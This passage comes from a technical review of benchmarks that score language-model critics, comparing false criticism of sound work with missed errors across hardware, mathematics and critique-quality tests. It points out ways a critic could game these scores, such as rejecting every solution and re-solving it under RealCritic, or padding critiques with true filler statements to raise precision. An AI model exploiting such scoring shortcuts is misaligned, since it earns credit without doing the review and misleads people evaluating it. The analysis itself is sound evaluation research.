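Mislabeled bugs had a much larger effect. Mahmud began with 120 designs and found six whose "buggy" module had sound logic. Three contained an explicit delay that made the simulated output arrive late, and the other three differed from the reference only in how the simulation started up. Approvals of these six modules had been counted as missed bugs and made up 59 of the original 118 misses. Excluding the six designs, 5% of the total, roughly doubled the ratio of false rejections to missed bugs, from less than three to 5.5.

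The earlier comparison of real and synthetic bugs used 42 of these designs. Each synthetic bug changed a single operator or value in the correct module. The 12 critics made 504 judgments of each kind of buggy module and missed the bug in 28 judgments of the real bugs and 9 of the synthetic ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to notice, whereas a model's own bug is in code that the model wrote to look right. The false-alarm rate on the identical correct modules was 22.0% in one run and 20.6% in the other. That difference can only be noise, so a gap of one or two points between critics means little.

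Running a critic several times and taking a vote didn't remove its false alarms. Mahmud drew five answers per module from three models, and at least 93% of the modules got five identical verdicts. Combining different models worked better. If a module counts as buggy only when Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reject it, only one false rejection remains, which must be the module that contradicts its specification. The combination misses four bugs, the same number as Haiku alone. But these two models were among the best of the 12, which nobody could have known before the test.

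Users also can't filter out a critic's errors just by discarding the verdicts it is unsure of. Google's Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and got 48 wrong. Some critics can tell correct modules from flawed ones better than their separate verdicts suggest. When GPT-4.1 saw both modules of a pair together, it picked the correct one in both orders 62% of the time, while its pair accuracy was 40%. On some designs, it could evidently tell which module was better but would still have rejected both when judging them separately. Ordinary review doesn't allow this comparison because there is no correct twin. Asking GPT-4.1 for its reason before its verdict also made it reject fewer correct modules.

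### When the critic checks several criteria

Models can also miss real problems more often than they flag sound work. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to check engineering requirements, which state what a system must do. One set came from a NASA challenge to design a small robotic manipulator for the International Space Station. Experts had judged each requirement by the quality criteria of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers. Over 100 runs, the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the requirements they accepted.

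Both rates varied substantially across criteria. The models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. Judging necessity or correctness requires knowing the system and its purpose, whereas a critic can often spot an ambiguous sentence from the wording alone. Newer models weren't consistently better, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made only a modest difference.

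An overall false-alarm rate can hide this variation. If a critic wrongly flags 1% of requirements on each of nine criteria and 40% on a tenth, its average is only 4.9%, but anyone who relies on the tenth criterion will soon stop trusting it. The average also understates how often a reader meets a false alarm, because the critic checks each requirement against every criterion. With eight criteria and an 11% false-alarm rate on each, independent of the others, 61% of faultless requirements would get at least one false flag. A benchmark of this kind should therefore report the rate for each criterion and the share of fully sound items that the critic does not flag.

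### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A critic that rejects a flawed item for a false reason, as the one that miscounted Heather's razors did, still gets full credit for its verdict. An author who follows that critique will fix the wrong thing.

Mahmud checked how often this happens by auditing all 1,309 correct detections of buggy modules. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each explanation with both modules and the simulation results, and a third settled their disagreements. In 1,234 cases, or 94%, the explanation identified the real defect. Another 50 explanations cited a defect that didn't exist, 23 were too vague to identify anything, and 2 remained in dispute. A person checked the 50 and confirmed that 48 cited a nonexistent defect.

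One design gives an example of the mistake. Its specification called for changes only on the clock signal, but the buggy module also responded to a reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module without mentioning the reset. They objected to an output declaration that the language allows.

Models that reject a lot of code look better in the audit than their false-alarm rates might suggest. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules, often inventing a bug to blame. But when there was a real bug, it blamed an imaginary one in only 9 of 112 detections, so it wasn't rejecting code at random. The audit is also lenient, because the judges were told to call an explanation false only if it missed the real defect. A critique that named the real bug and added an imaginary one would still pass, so 4% is a minimum for false criticism among the audited detections.

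A bigger problem is that a critique can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 100 competition mathematics problems from the 2024 CriticBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, critiqued the solutions, and graduate students in science and engineering judged the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all the critiques had a right verdict and a poor analysis, which means about a third of the right verdicts were poorly supported.

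The students rated a critique with a correct verdict as poor if its analysis missed the true error in a flawed solution, or if it claimed an error in some step of a sound solution before approving the whole. The published results don't separate these two cases, so they don't show how many of the critiques contained a false criticism of sound work. The ratings of critiques with wrong verdicts are even less useful here, because the students marked those as poor only if the analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that invented an error in a sound solution and then called the solution flawed counted as high quality.

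The two checks aren't directly comparable. The hardware critics gave a short reason for rejecting a small module, while Qwen analyzed solutions step by step and had more chances to make a mistake. The audit of hardware critiques also covered only flawed items. Both checks still show that a detection rate based on verdicts is an upper limit on how often the critic finds the actual flaw.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

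*RealCritic* scores a critic by the share of problems for which its final answer is right, rather than by its verdicts. The critic reads a problem and a solution, checks the steps in order, stops at the first error and writes a corrected solution. If it finds no error, it repeats the original answer. A critic that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason will usually fail to correct it and so get no credit.

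The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. About half of the solutions have the right answer, so a critic that approves everything scores about 50%. If *r* is the share of wrong answers that the critic repairs and *s* is the share of right answers that it spoils, then on a balanced set

score = ½*r* + ½(1 − *s*).

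The false-alarm rate doesn't appear in this formula. A false criticism of a sound solution lowers the score only if the revised answer is wrong. In the razor problem, the sound solution gives 25 cents. A critic that wrongly claims that the coupon can't be combined with the sale will leave the coupon out, divide $4 by eight and get 50 cents, so it loses the point. A critic that wrongly claims that the solution never counts the razors can count them again, get 25 cents and receive full marks.

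The reduction in the penalty can be very large. A critic might reject 40% of sound solutions but still reach the right answer in nine out of ten of those cases. On a balanced test, its false alarms would lower verdict accuracy by 20 points, but here they lower the score by only 2. A model that is better at solving the problems loses fewer points for rejecting sound solutions.

A model could reject every solution and solve each problem from scratch. Its false-alarm rate would be 100%, but its score would equal its ordinary accuracy on the problems. Four of the six models that Tang and colleagues tested would have scored higher this way. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, averaged 64.0% when it solved the problems directly and 57.2% when it critiqued other models' solutions.

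Tang and colleagues foresaw this shortcut and worded the instructions to discourage it. They also wrote a check to detect critics that solve the problem before criticizing, or that point out an error and then avoid fixing it. Because 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the required procedure, they left the check out of the regular scoring. The check wouldn't have caught the razor example, because a critic that states a false objection, "corrects" it and gets the right answer has followed the procedure.

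False criticism does lower scores when the problems are hard for the critic. Half of the solutions to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were right at first, but only 26.8% were right after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised them. It must have spoiled nearly half of the right answers, or more if it corrected any wrong ones. When the six models reviewed their own solutions, average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points for five of them and rose by 3.3 points for OpenAI's o1-mini.

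Sound items change the ranking under this rule too. Tang and colleagues also ran three of the models on a separate set in which every solution was wrong, so *s* did not affect their scores. If a model repairs wrong answers at about the same rate in both sets, the formula gives a rough estimate of the share of right answers it left intact.

| Critic | Wrong answers repaired (all-flawed set) | Score on the balanced set | Right answers kept (estimate) |
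|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5% | 55.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 57.2% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 37.5% | 58.7% | 80% |

The critics rank in exactly the opposite order on the balanced set as on the flawed one. The critic that fixed the most wrong answers also seems to have turned the most right answers into wrong ones.

Scoring by correction has one advantage on sound items: it tolerates bad labels. For the solutions with right answers, Tang and colleagues deliberately chose the work of weaker models, whose reasoning is often muddled. One such solution correctly finds that 1/2¹⁰ has 10 decimal places, but its argument makes no sense. A critic would be justified in objecting, but a score based on verdicts would count the objection as a false alarm. *RealCritic*'s rule doesn't penalize the critic as long as its own answer is also 10.

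The same leniency can carry over into training. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques while referring to a correct solution, then trained it only on the critiques whose corrections it judged fully right. This filter removes critiques that fail to produce a right correction, but a critique that invents a flaw in a sound solution and then "corrects" it to the right answer can pass.

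Training raised the share of wrong answers that the model repaired from 39.7% to 50.0%, and its score on balanced solutions from 57.7% to 62.1%. By the same rough estimate, it kept 76% of the right answers before training and 74% afterward. Nearly all of the improvement seems to have come from repairing more wrong answers, with no gain in keeping right ones.

In the same study, Tang and colleagues applied a stricter rule to ProcessBench, requiring a critic to correct the first wrong step of a mathematical solution as well as name it. A critic gets no credit for a flawed solution if it names the right step but misunderstands it, or if it ignores the steps and solves the problem afresh. The score still depends on accuracy on sound solutions, so a critic that rejects everything can't score highly, however good its own answers are. On this test and a similar one, training raised the model's average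 from 37.8 to 45.0, while o1-mini scored 58.9.

This suggests using a different test for each kind of item. On flawed work, the critic should be required to produce a correction, which reveals when it has reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. On sound work, it should be required to report no flaw, whether or not its own answer would have been correct. The second test is fair only if someone has checked the work's reasoning as well as its answer, so *RealCritic*'s muddled solutions would not qualify.

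## Scoring where the error lies in step-by-step reasoning

Asking a critic for a correction also tests whether it can solve the problem, so asking where the work first goes wrong is a more direct check on its reasons. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, divided into steps numbered from 0. Of the solutions, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 do not. The critic outputs the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Researchers still use the test, most recently in *GPRM* (November 2026), a paper on training models to score reasoning steps.

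One problem asks for the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution states that cosines repeat every 360° (step 0) and reduces 568° to 208° (step 1). Step 2 applies the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn 208° into −28°. Step 3 replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°. The correct answer is 152, and the critic should output 2.

The reasoning in step 3 is valid but starts from a wrong value, so two experts could reasonably disagree about whether to call the step an error. Only the first error counts, so that no one has to decide how to label steps like this.

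### How experts labeled the solutions

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. The problems come from four existing collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step. They counted as errors wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts, as well as missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. They found the harder problems difficult to judge, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

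Three experts labeled each solution. If they disagreed, more experts labeled it until three agreed. If no three of five experts agreed, the solution was discarded. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Removing them, like excluding disputed sentences in CELS, probably makes critics' false-alarm rates look too low.

The experts also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems in MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A benchmark that treated every solution with the right answer as sound would therefore penalize good critics. On Omni-MATH, a perfect critic would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 52%.

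### How the F1 score treats false alarms

The *ProcessBench* F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions, where the critic must name exactly the right step, and accuracy on sound ones, where it must answer −1. Zheng and colleagues chose this score to balance being overly critical against being unable to find errors. A critic with 90% accuracy on flawed solutions and 30% on sound ones scores 45%, although the plain average is 60%. A critic that always reports an error scores zero. The ordinary F1 for verdicts would give that critic 79% on *ProcessBench*, because about two thirds of the solutions are flawed.

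A harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower of its two numbers. If *a* is the accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* the accuracy on sound ones, a small gain in *b* raises the score (*a*/*b*)² times as much as an equal gain in *a*. For the critic with 90% accuracy on flawed solutions and 30% on sound ones, that factor is nine, so its score would gain most from reducing false alarms.

The incentive is reversed for a lenient critic. Qwen2.5-Math-72B located 19.5% of the errors on OlympiadBench and accepted 97.3% of the sound solutions, for a score of 32.5. If it located 30% of the errors and accepted only 80% of the sound solutions, its score would increase to 43.6, even though its false-alarm rate would rise from about 3% to 20%. False alarms lower the score sharply only when they are already the critic's main weakness.

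The table gives the separate accuracies on OlympiadBench for eight of the models.

| Critic | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.1% | 69.9% | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 19.5% | 97.3% | 32.5 |
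| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.1% | 99.1% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 1.5% | 2.8 |

The models in the last two rows have almost the same score for opposite reasons, since one approves nearly everything and the other almost nothing. The two 70B Llama models have identical scores, but the older one rejected 30% of the sound solutions and the newer one rejected 6%.

GPT-4o outscores Llama 3.3 by almost five points, but it would be a worse reviewer of mostly sound work. If 5% of solutions were flawed, at most 5% of GPT-4o's flags would name a real first error, compared with at most 22% of Llama 3.3's. (The true figures would be lower, since both models also flag wrong steps in the wrong place.)

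Over-criticism often increases as problems get harder. GPT-4o rejected 9% of the sound solutions on GSM8K but 42% on OlympiadBench, while o1-mini rejected between 2% and 8% on all four collections. These models date from 2024, so the pattern matters more now than the ranking.

Voting also affects the results. Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times and used its most common answer, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. With a single answer, Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 32% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, less than half its rate with voting, probably because its false alarms fell on different steps in different runs, while every approval was the same answer, −1. Voting can't help when a critic makes the same false objection every time, which may be why Mahmud's hardware critics, whose verdicts rarely changed between runs, had no such gain. Voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance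 of the sound OlympiadBench solutions from 46% to 34%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The tester has to choose the threshold score below which a step counts as wrong. For two Skywork models, the researchers used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K. With that threshold, the larger model accepted 32% of the sound solutions in OlympiadBench. With the threshold that worked best on OlympiadBench, it accepted 48% and also located slightly more errors. Some of its apparent over-criticism was therefore due to a threshold chosen for easier problems.

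### What guessing would score

A critic that always flags something will sometimes name the right step by luck. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a method using only a step's position could locate the error in at most about 19% to 23% of flawed *ProcessBench* solutions. Llama 3.1 8B located 32% of the first errors on Omni-MATH, where the positional limit is 22.5%, so it had some skill at finding errors. But it flagged nearly every solution there and had almost no skill at recognizing correct ones.

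Even a guesser that blindly mixed flags and approvals in the best proportion would have an F1 of only about 20. Pandit and colleagues compare location scores on *Hard2Verify* with a random score of 50, which assumes that a guesser finds the exact step half the time. A random score of 50 is reasonable for a yes-or-no verdict on one step but far too high for picking one step out of many. Some of the critics they describe as worse than random are probably better than random guessing.

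### Scoring every wrong step

*ProcessBench* has the critic name only the first error, which allows at most one flag per solution, so it can't measure whether a critic would add several false criticisms to a real one. In other benchmarks, the critic judges every step. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain errors. It has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labeled steps. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

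The *PRMBench* score combines two ordinary F1 scores, one with wrong steps as the positive class and one with correct steps. A critic that flags a correct step loses precision on the first and recall on the second. Weighting the two equally reproduces the published scores for individual models. With this weighting, the score penalizes too much criticism far more than too little. A model that rejects every step would score about 14, while one that accepts every step would score about 46, because most steps are correct.

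Several process reward models accepted nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps and caught 21.2% of the wrong ones, for a score of 60.0. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95.0% and caught 13.0%, for a score of 54.2. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the correct steps and catching 58.2% of the wrong ones, but its score of 66.8 was only 6.8 points above ReasonEval-7B's.

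In the same comparison, Skywork's 7B process reward model was strict rather than lenient. It accepted 30.1% of the correct steps, caught 79.7% of the wrong ones and scored 36.2. But in the main results, the same model scored 65.1 overall and 93.2 on solutions without errors, which it couldn't have done while rejecting 70% of correct steps. The two results may come from different thresholds, and they don't establish that strictness is a fixed trait of the model.

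*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar score to problems with images. It tests separately whether models can find the first error and whether they can find all errors, and a model can rank very differently on the two tasks. Of 12 models, InternVL2.5-38B had the best score for first errors (55.3) and the worst for all errors (28.2). Every other model scored at least 48 on the second task, where random guessing gets 50. Such a low score would be consistent with flagging far too many steps, but it is an average of two F1 scores, so it can't confirm this.

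Reasoning models produce much longer solutions, in which they try several approaches and check their own work. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 such solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments). Because single steps would be too small to judge, GPT-4 grouped them into sections, with an average of 16 per solution. The critic has to list every section that contains an error.

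A false flag on DeltaBench lowers a critic's precision, and the final score is the critic's average F1 across traces. GPT-4 Turbo came first with a recall of 57.2%, a precision of 37.4% and an F1 of 40.8, so on average more than six in ten of its flags were wrong. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro had almost the same precision, 37.0%, but scored 35.3, mostly because it found only 39.7% of the wrong sections. A critic that flagged every section would match GPT-4 Turbo's F1 if about 26% of the sections in each trace were wrong.

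DeltaBench also provides little evidence of how critics handle correct reasoning, because automatic checks selected traces likely to contain errors before people labeled them. The rule for process reward models makes it even harder to measure whether they avoid false criticism. It flags any section whose score is more than one standard deviation below the dataset average, so some sections will almost always be flagged, however good the reasoning is.

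### Harder proofs and stricter labels

*Hard2Verify* contains solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof. Its experts also labeled the steps after the first error. To avoid ambiguity about these steps, they marked any step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong, even if its own reasoning is valid. In the cosine example, step 3 would count as an error. A critic that finds the first mistake can get credit for flagging each step that depends on it, although an author would regard all those flags as one criticism.

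Pandit and colleagues score verdicts on single steps with the *ProcessBench* formula, so a false flag lowers the accuracy on the 1,080 correct steps. They also run the *ProcessBench* task itself, in which the critic names only the first wrong step. In that task, flagging any step of a sound solution lowers the accuracy on sound solutions, and flagging any step other than the first wrong one in a flawed solution counts as a miss.

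| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Sound solutions accepted | First error located | F1 for first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 92.9% | 41.8% | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 28.1% | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

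Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3 here because it missed most errors and also rejected 44% of the sound solutions. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it approved almost every solution. The Qwen result is uncertain because its published percentages are consistent with a subset of about 100 solutions, only 18 of them sound. Even the other critics' percentages imply only 42 sound solutions, so one false alarm changes a critic's false-alarm rate by more than two points.

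The Qwen model looks lenient when scored on individual steps but overcritical when scored on whole solutions, because one false flag rejects the whole solution. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct steps. If those errors were independent, it would reject about 41% of sound nine-step solutions. But when Pandit and colleagues used its step labels to derive verdicts on whole solutions, it rejected 14%, so its false flags must have been concentrated in certain solutions.

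The form of the question also affects how often a model rejects sound solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 20 of the 42 sound solutions when asked directly for the first wrong step, but 8 when asked to label every step.

The same step labels show how often a correct rejection points to the wrong step. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the right one in only 107. More than a quarter of its correct rejections therefore flagged the wrong step first. Some of these flags came too early, on a correct step, and are false criticisms. Others came too late, on a step that may itself be wrong. The location score is zero in both cases.

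*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a way to limit how many false flags accumulate. An AI agent checks a proof one step at a time and must re-examine any step it flags before rejecting the proof. If the objection doesn't hold up, the step goes back on the list of steps to check. But the agent also rejects the proof after resuming five times without progress. This rule prevents an endless loop, but it could lead the agent to reject a sound but difficult proof because it failed to understand a step.

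*VerifierBench*, part of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), tests whether critics can judge model-written proofs in advanced mathematics. Several models accepted flawed proofs too often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, with 65.1 on a measure that also considers the critic's reasons and where it locates the error. Most of the strongest models scored between 60 and 65, so stronger general reasoning didn't reliably make a better critic.

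### Whether missed errors are worse than false flags

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the leniency of these models to their training data. In PRM800K, a large collection of human-labeled solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. Even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. The usual training method scores each step separately, so a model can do well on this data by approving most steps.

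Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs of candidate next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect, and rewards it for scoring the correct one higher. To get more pairs, Agrawal and colleagues take later steps from a solution and treat them as incorrect because they come too early. Some of these steps are true statements, so training on them might make a model give lower scores to correct steps that skip ahead.

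On *PRMBench*, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that a 7B Qwen model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps the model rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The combined score improved from 65.5 to 68.0. If 5% of steps were wrong, however, the share of rejected steps that were actually wrong would fall from 27% to 18%.

On *ProcessBench*, the same kind of change lowered the score for olympiad problems. After the third round of training, accuracy on flawed OlympiadBench solutions had risen from 54.6% to 58.5%, but accuracy on sound ones had fallen from 85.5% to 72.6%, which lowered F1 from 66.7 to 64.8. (The table labels the accuracy on flawed solutions "TPR", the reverse of how the paper uses the term elsewhere.) A stricter critic can therefore score higher on one benchmark and lower on another, even when both are meant to balance the two kinds of error.

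Agrawal and colleagues defend the tradeoff using the example of best-of-*N* selection, in which a model generates many solutions and a process reward model picks one. If the reward model accepts some wrong solutions, generating more samples can't remove them all from the accepted pool. If it only rejects some right ones, another right solution will eventually turn up. They conclude that accepting wrong solutions limits the final accuracy, whereas rejecting right ones only slows the search.

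Their own formula supports a weaker conclusion. Let *p* be the share of generated solutions that are right, *r* the share of right ones that the picker rejects, and *w* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. With many samples, the chance of picking a right solution approaches

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*).

If 30% of solutions are right and the picker accepts 20% of the wrong ones, the limit on its accuracy is 68% when it rejects no right solutions and 52% when it rejects half of them. False rejections are harmless in the long run only when the picker accepts no wrong solutions, but PRISM accepts nearly half of the wrong steps.

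The tradeoff can still be worthwhile for selection, because PRISM reduced accepted errors by much more than it increased false rejections. Agrawal and colleagues had mixed results when they used PRISM to train a small model. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on a set of MATH problems, but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

### What a step number cannot tell

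A first-error score does not cover anything after the first error. A critic that identifies an error in step 2 gets full credit even if it misses a mistake in step 7 that would invalidate the proof by itself, or if its written critique makes false claims about steps 3 to 6. Barkallah and colleagues address the false claims by reporting the average number of false errors per proof, so an author can see directly how many unfounded objections to expect.

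A reasoning model may make a mistake and later correct it, in which case the first wrong step doesn't affect the result. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier mistake. *ExComm* (2026) has a critic report both the step where an error enters and the step, if any, where the solver corrects it. Under the *ProcessBench* rule, a critic that judges a repaired solution to be fine overall would be marked wrong.

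Scoring by location also doesn't measure severity. An unjustified inference that a sentence could fix counts as much as a false theorem. *PRMBench* even treats redundant and circular steps as errors in two of its nine categories, which make up about a quarter of its problems. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness. The benchmark therefore rewards some nitpicks, since a critic that flags every harmless repetition would score better than one that flags none.

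Finally, the critic can name the right step for a false reason. In the cosine example, a critic could reject step 2 by wrongly claiming that 180 − 208 isn't −28, and it would still get full credit for answering 2. *VerifierBench* guards against this by having another model compare the critic's reasons with experts' notes, and *AdvancedMathBench* reports that scoring only the verdict substantially overestimates critics' ability. Testers don't always use such checks even when they exist. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) includes a benchmark whose full version asks for the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction, but the paper's evaluation scores only the step.

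## Scoring a written critique claim by claim

Some benchmarks check a critic's reasons directly by scoring the text of the critique. This is difficult because a critique longer than a sentence is often partly right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed breaking the text into small statements and judging each one. Their method, MetaCritique, gives a critique one score for truth and another for coverage.

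### How MetaCritique works

GPT-4 does the writing and judging in four steps:

1. It writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. It splits the critic's critique and the reference critique into atomic information units, the smallest statements that still make sense on their own.
3. It judges whether each unit of the critic's critique is true, given the question, the answer under review and the reference answer. The share of true units is the precision.
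4. It judges whether the critic's critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique. The share it covers is the recall.

The overall score is the F1 of precision and recall. Step 3 tests each unit against the facts, so a true objection doesn't lower precision just because the reference critique lacks it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model is told that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and it must say which of them is injured. The right answer is Nick, but the model chose Kevin. Vicuna-33B, an open model, then wrote a critique calling the answer correct and its justification unclear.

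This critique has seven units, and two are false: that the answer is correct, and that the justification should focus on Kevin being versatile because he isn't injured. The five true ones include that Nick is confined to bed and that the model should explain itself more clearly. Precision is therefore 5/7, or 71%. The critique covers two of the five units in the reference critique but not the one saying that the answer is wrong, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. The combined score is

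F1 = 2 × (5/7) × (2/5) / (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39, or about 0.51.

(The paper prints 10/39, which is an arithmetic error.) A critique that approved a wrong answer thus scored 0.51. A critique saying only that the answer is wrong and should be Nick would have had 100% precision. If it covered two of the five reference units, its F1 would have been 0.57, only slightly higher.

MetaCritique's precision measures how truthful the critique is in general, not the share of the critic's flags that are real flaws. In this example, Vicuna's two false statements are undeserved praise and bad advice, and neither accuses the answer of a flaw it doesn't have.

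### Equal scores, unequal numbers of false statements

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 answers from 16 datasets, covering question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models. Two postgraduate students judged every unit, and a third reviewed their work. The table pools all the units of each kind. The last row is calculated from the published averages and rates.

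| | Human critiques | Model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Units per critique | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Precision | 87.6% | 71.9% |
| Recall | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| F1 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| False units per 100 critiques | 41 | 228 |

The human critiques had higher precision and lower recall than the model critiques, and the F1 scores were almost equal. Averaging critique by critique brings the scores even closer, to 58.24 and 58.20. Despite the similar scores, the model critiques made more than five times as many false statements per critique. They covered 374 of the 702 reference units, compared with 342 for the human critiques, but made 187 more false statements.

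F1 hides this for two reasons. First, precision is a proportion, so a long critique can contain many more false statements than a short one without scoring much lower. Second, F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is more sensitive to the lower of precision and recall, which here is recall. At the human critiques' precision and recall, a small gain in recall raises F1 about 3.2 times as much as an equal gain in precision. For the model critiques, the factor is 1.8.

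A leaderboard that GPT-4 scored with the same method shows this effect. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to write critiques, came first with an F1 of 71, although 24% of its statements were false. The human critiques had the highest precision, 83%, but came fourth out of five.

GPT-4 judged single units about as reliably as a person. It agreed with the students on 88–89% of judgments of truth and 85–87% of judgments of coverage. Another student, tested on a sample, agreed with them on 86–90% and 85–86%. The F1 scores from GPT-4's judgments correlated with those from the students' judgments at 0.84 for human critiques and 0.89 for model critiques. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.39.

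These correlations are evidence that GPT-4 can do the students' labeling, but not that F1 measures critique quality, because the students' scores use the same formula, units and reference critiques. For human critiques, GPT-4's recall alone correlated with the students' F1 as strongly as its full F1 did (0.84), while its precision alone correlated at 0.36. The combined score therefore ranks these critiques mostly by how much of the reference critique they cover.

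In a more independent test, GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once with each of two competing critiques. The critique with the higher MetaCritique score usually led to the better revision, according to both GPT-4 and human judges. However, Sun and colleagues chose only flawed answers, so the test didn't measure whether critics would make sound answers worse.

### What counting statements misses

A critic can raise its precision with true statements that criticize nothing. Suppose it reviews the correct solution to the razor problem and writes that razors come four to a pack, that a pack costs $4.00, that Heather has a coupon and that she buys two packs. It then objects that coupons don't combine with sale offers. If each of these five statements counts as one unit, precision is 80%, although the critic's only objection is false.

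This padding needn't be deliberate. The instructions for splitting critiques include an example in which an answer wrongly rejects sunlight as the oldest source of heat on Earth. The example splits the objection to this answer into six units, four of which are plain facts, such as that sunlight comes to Earth. It is reasonable to include facts that support the objection, but they would count just as much if they supported nothing. A critic that explains its objections at length will tend to have higher precision than one that states them briefly.

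Equal weighting also penalizes a false central claim no more than a false aside. Vicuna lost one unit out of seven for stating that the answer is correct. It would have lost the same amount if it had rejected the answer but misstated a detail about Nick. An author who believed the first error would leave the answer wrong, while the second would probably do no harm.

### CriticEval and its reference critiques

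*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the whole critique a single rating. The benchmark covers nine tasks: translation, general chat, question answering, summarization, harmlessness, mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved by writing programs, coding with execution results, and coding without them. It tests four abilities, with up to two kinds of score for each.

| Ability | Objective score | Subjective score |
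|---|---|---|
| Feedback on one answer | Rank correlation between the critic's ratings of answers and people's | 1–10 for the text |
| Comparison of two answers | Share of pairs in which the critic prefers the right one in both orders | 1–10 for the text |
| Correction of an answer | Share of corrected mathematics solutions and programs that pass | 1–10 on the other five tasks |
| Feedback on feedback | Rank correlation between the critic's ratings of critiques and people's | None |

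For the subjective scores, GPT-4 compares the critic's text with a reference critique assigned a score of 8. GPT-4-turbo drafted the references and people revised them.

The objective score for feedback is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the ratings, so a critic that rates every answer two points too low scores the same as one that rates them all correctly. The subjective score can reflect a false criticism, but it combines everything about the critique into one number.

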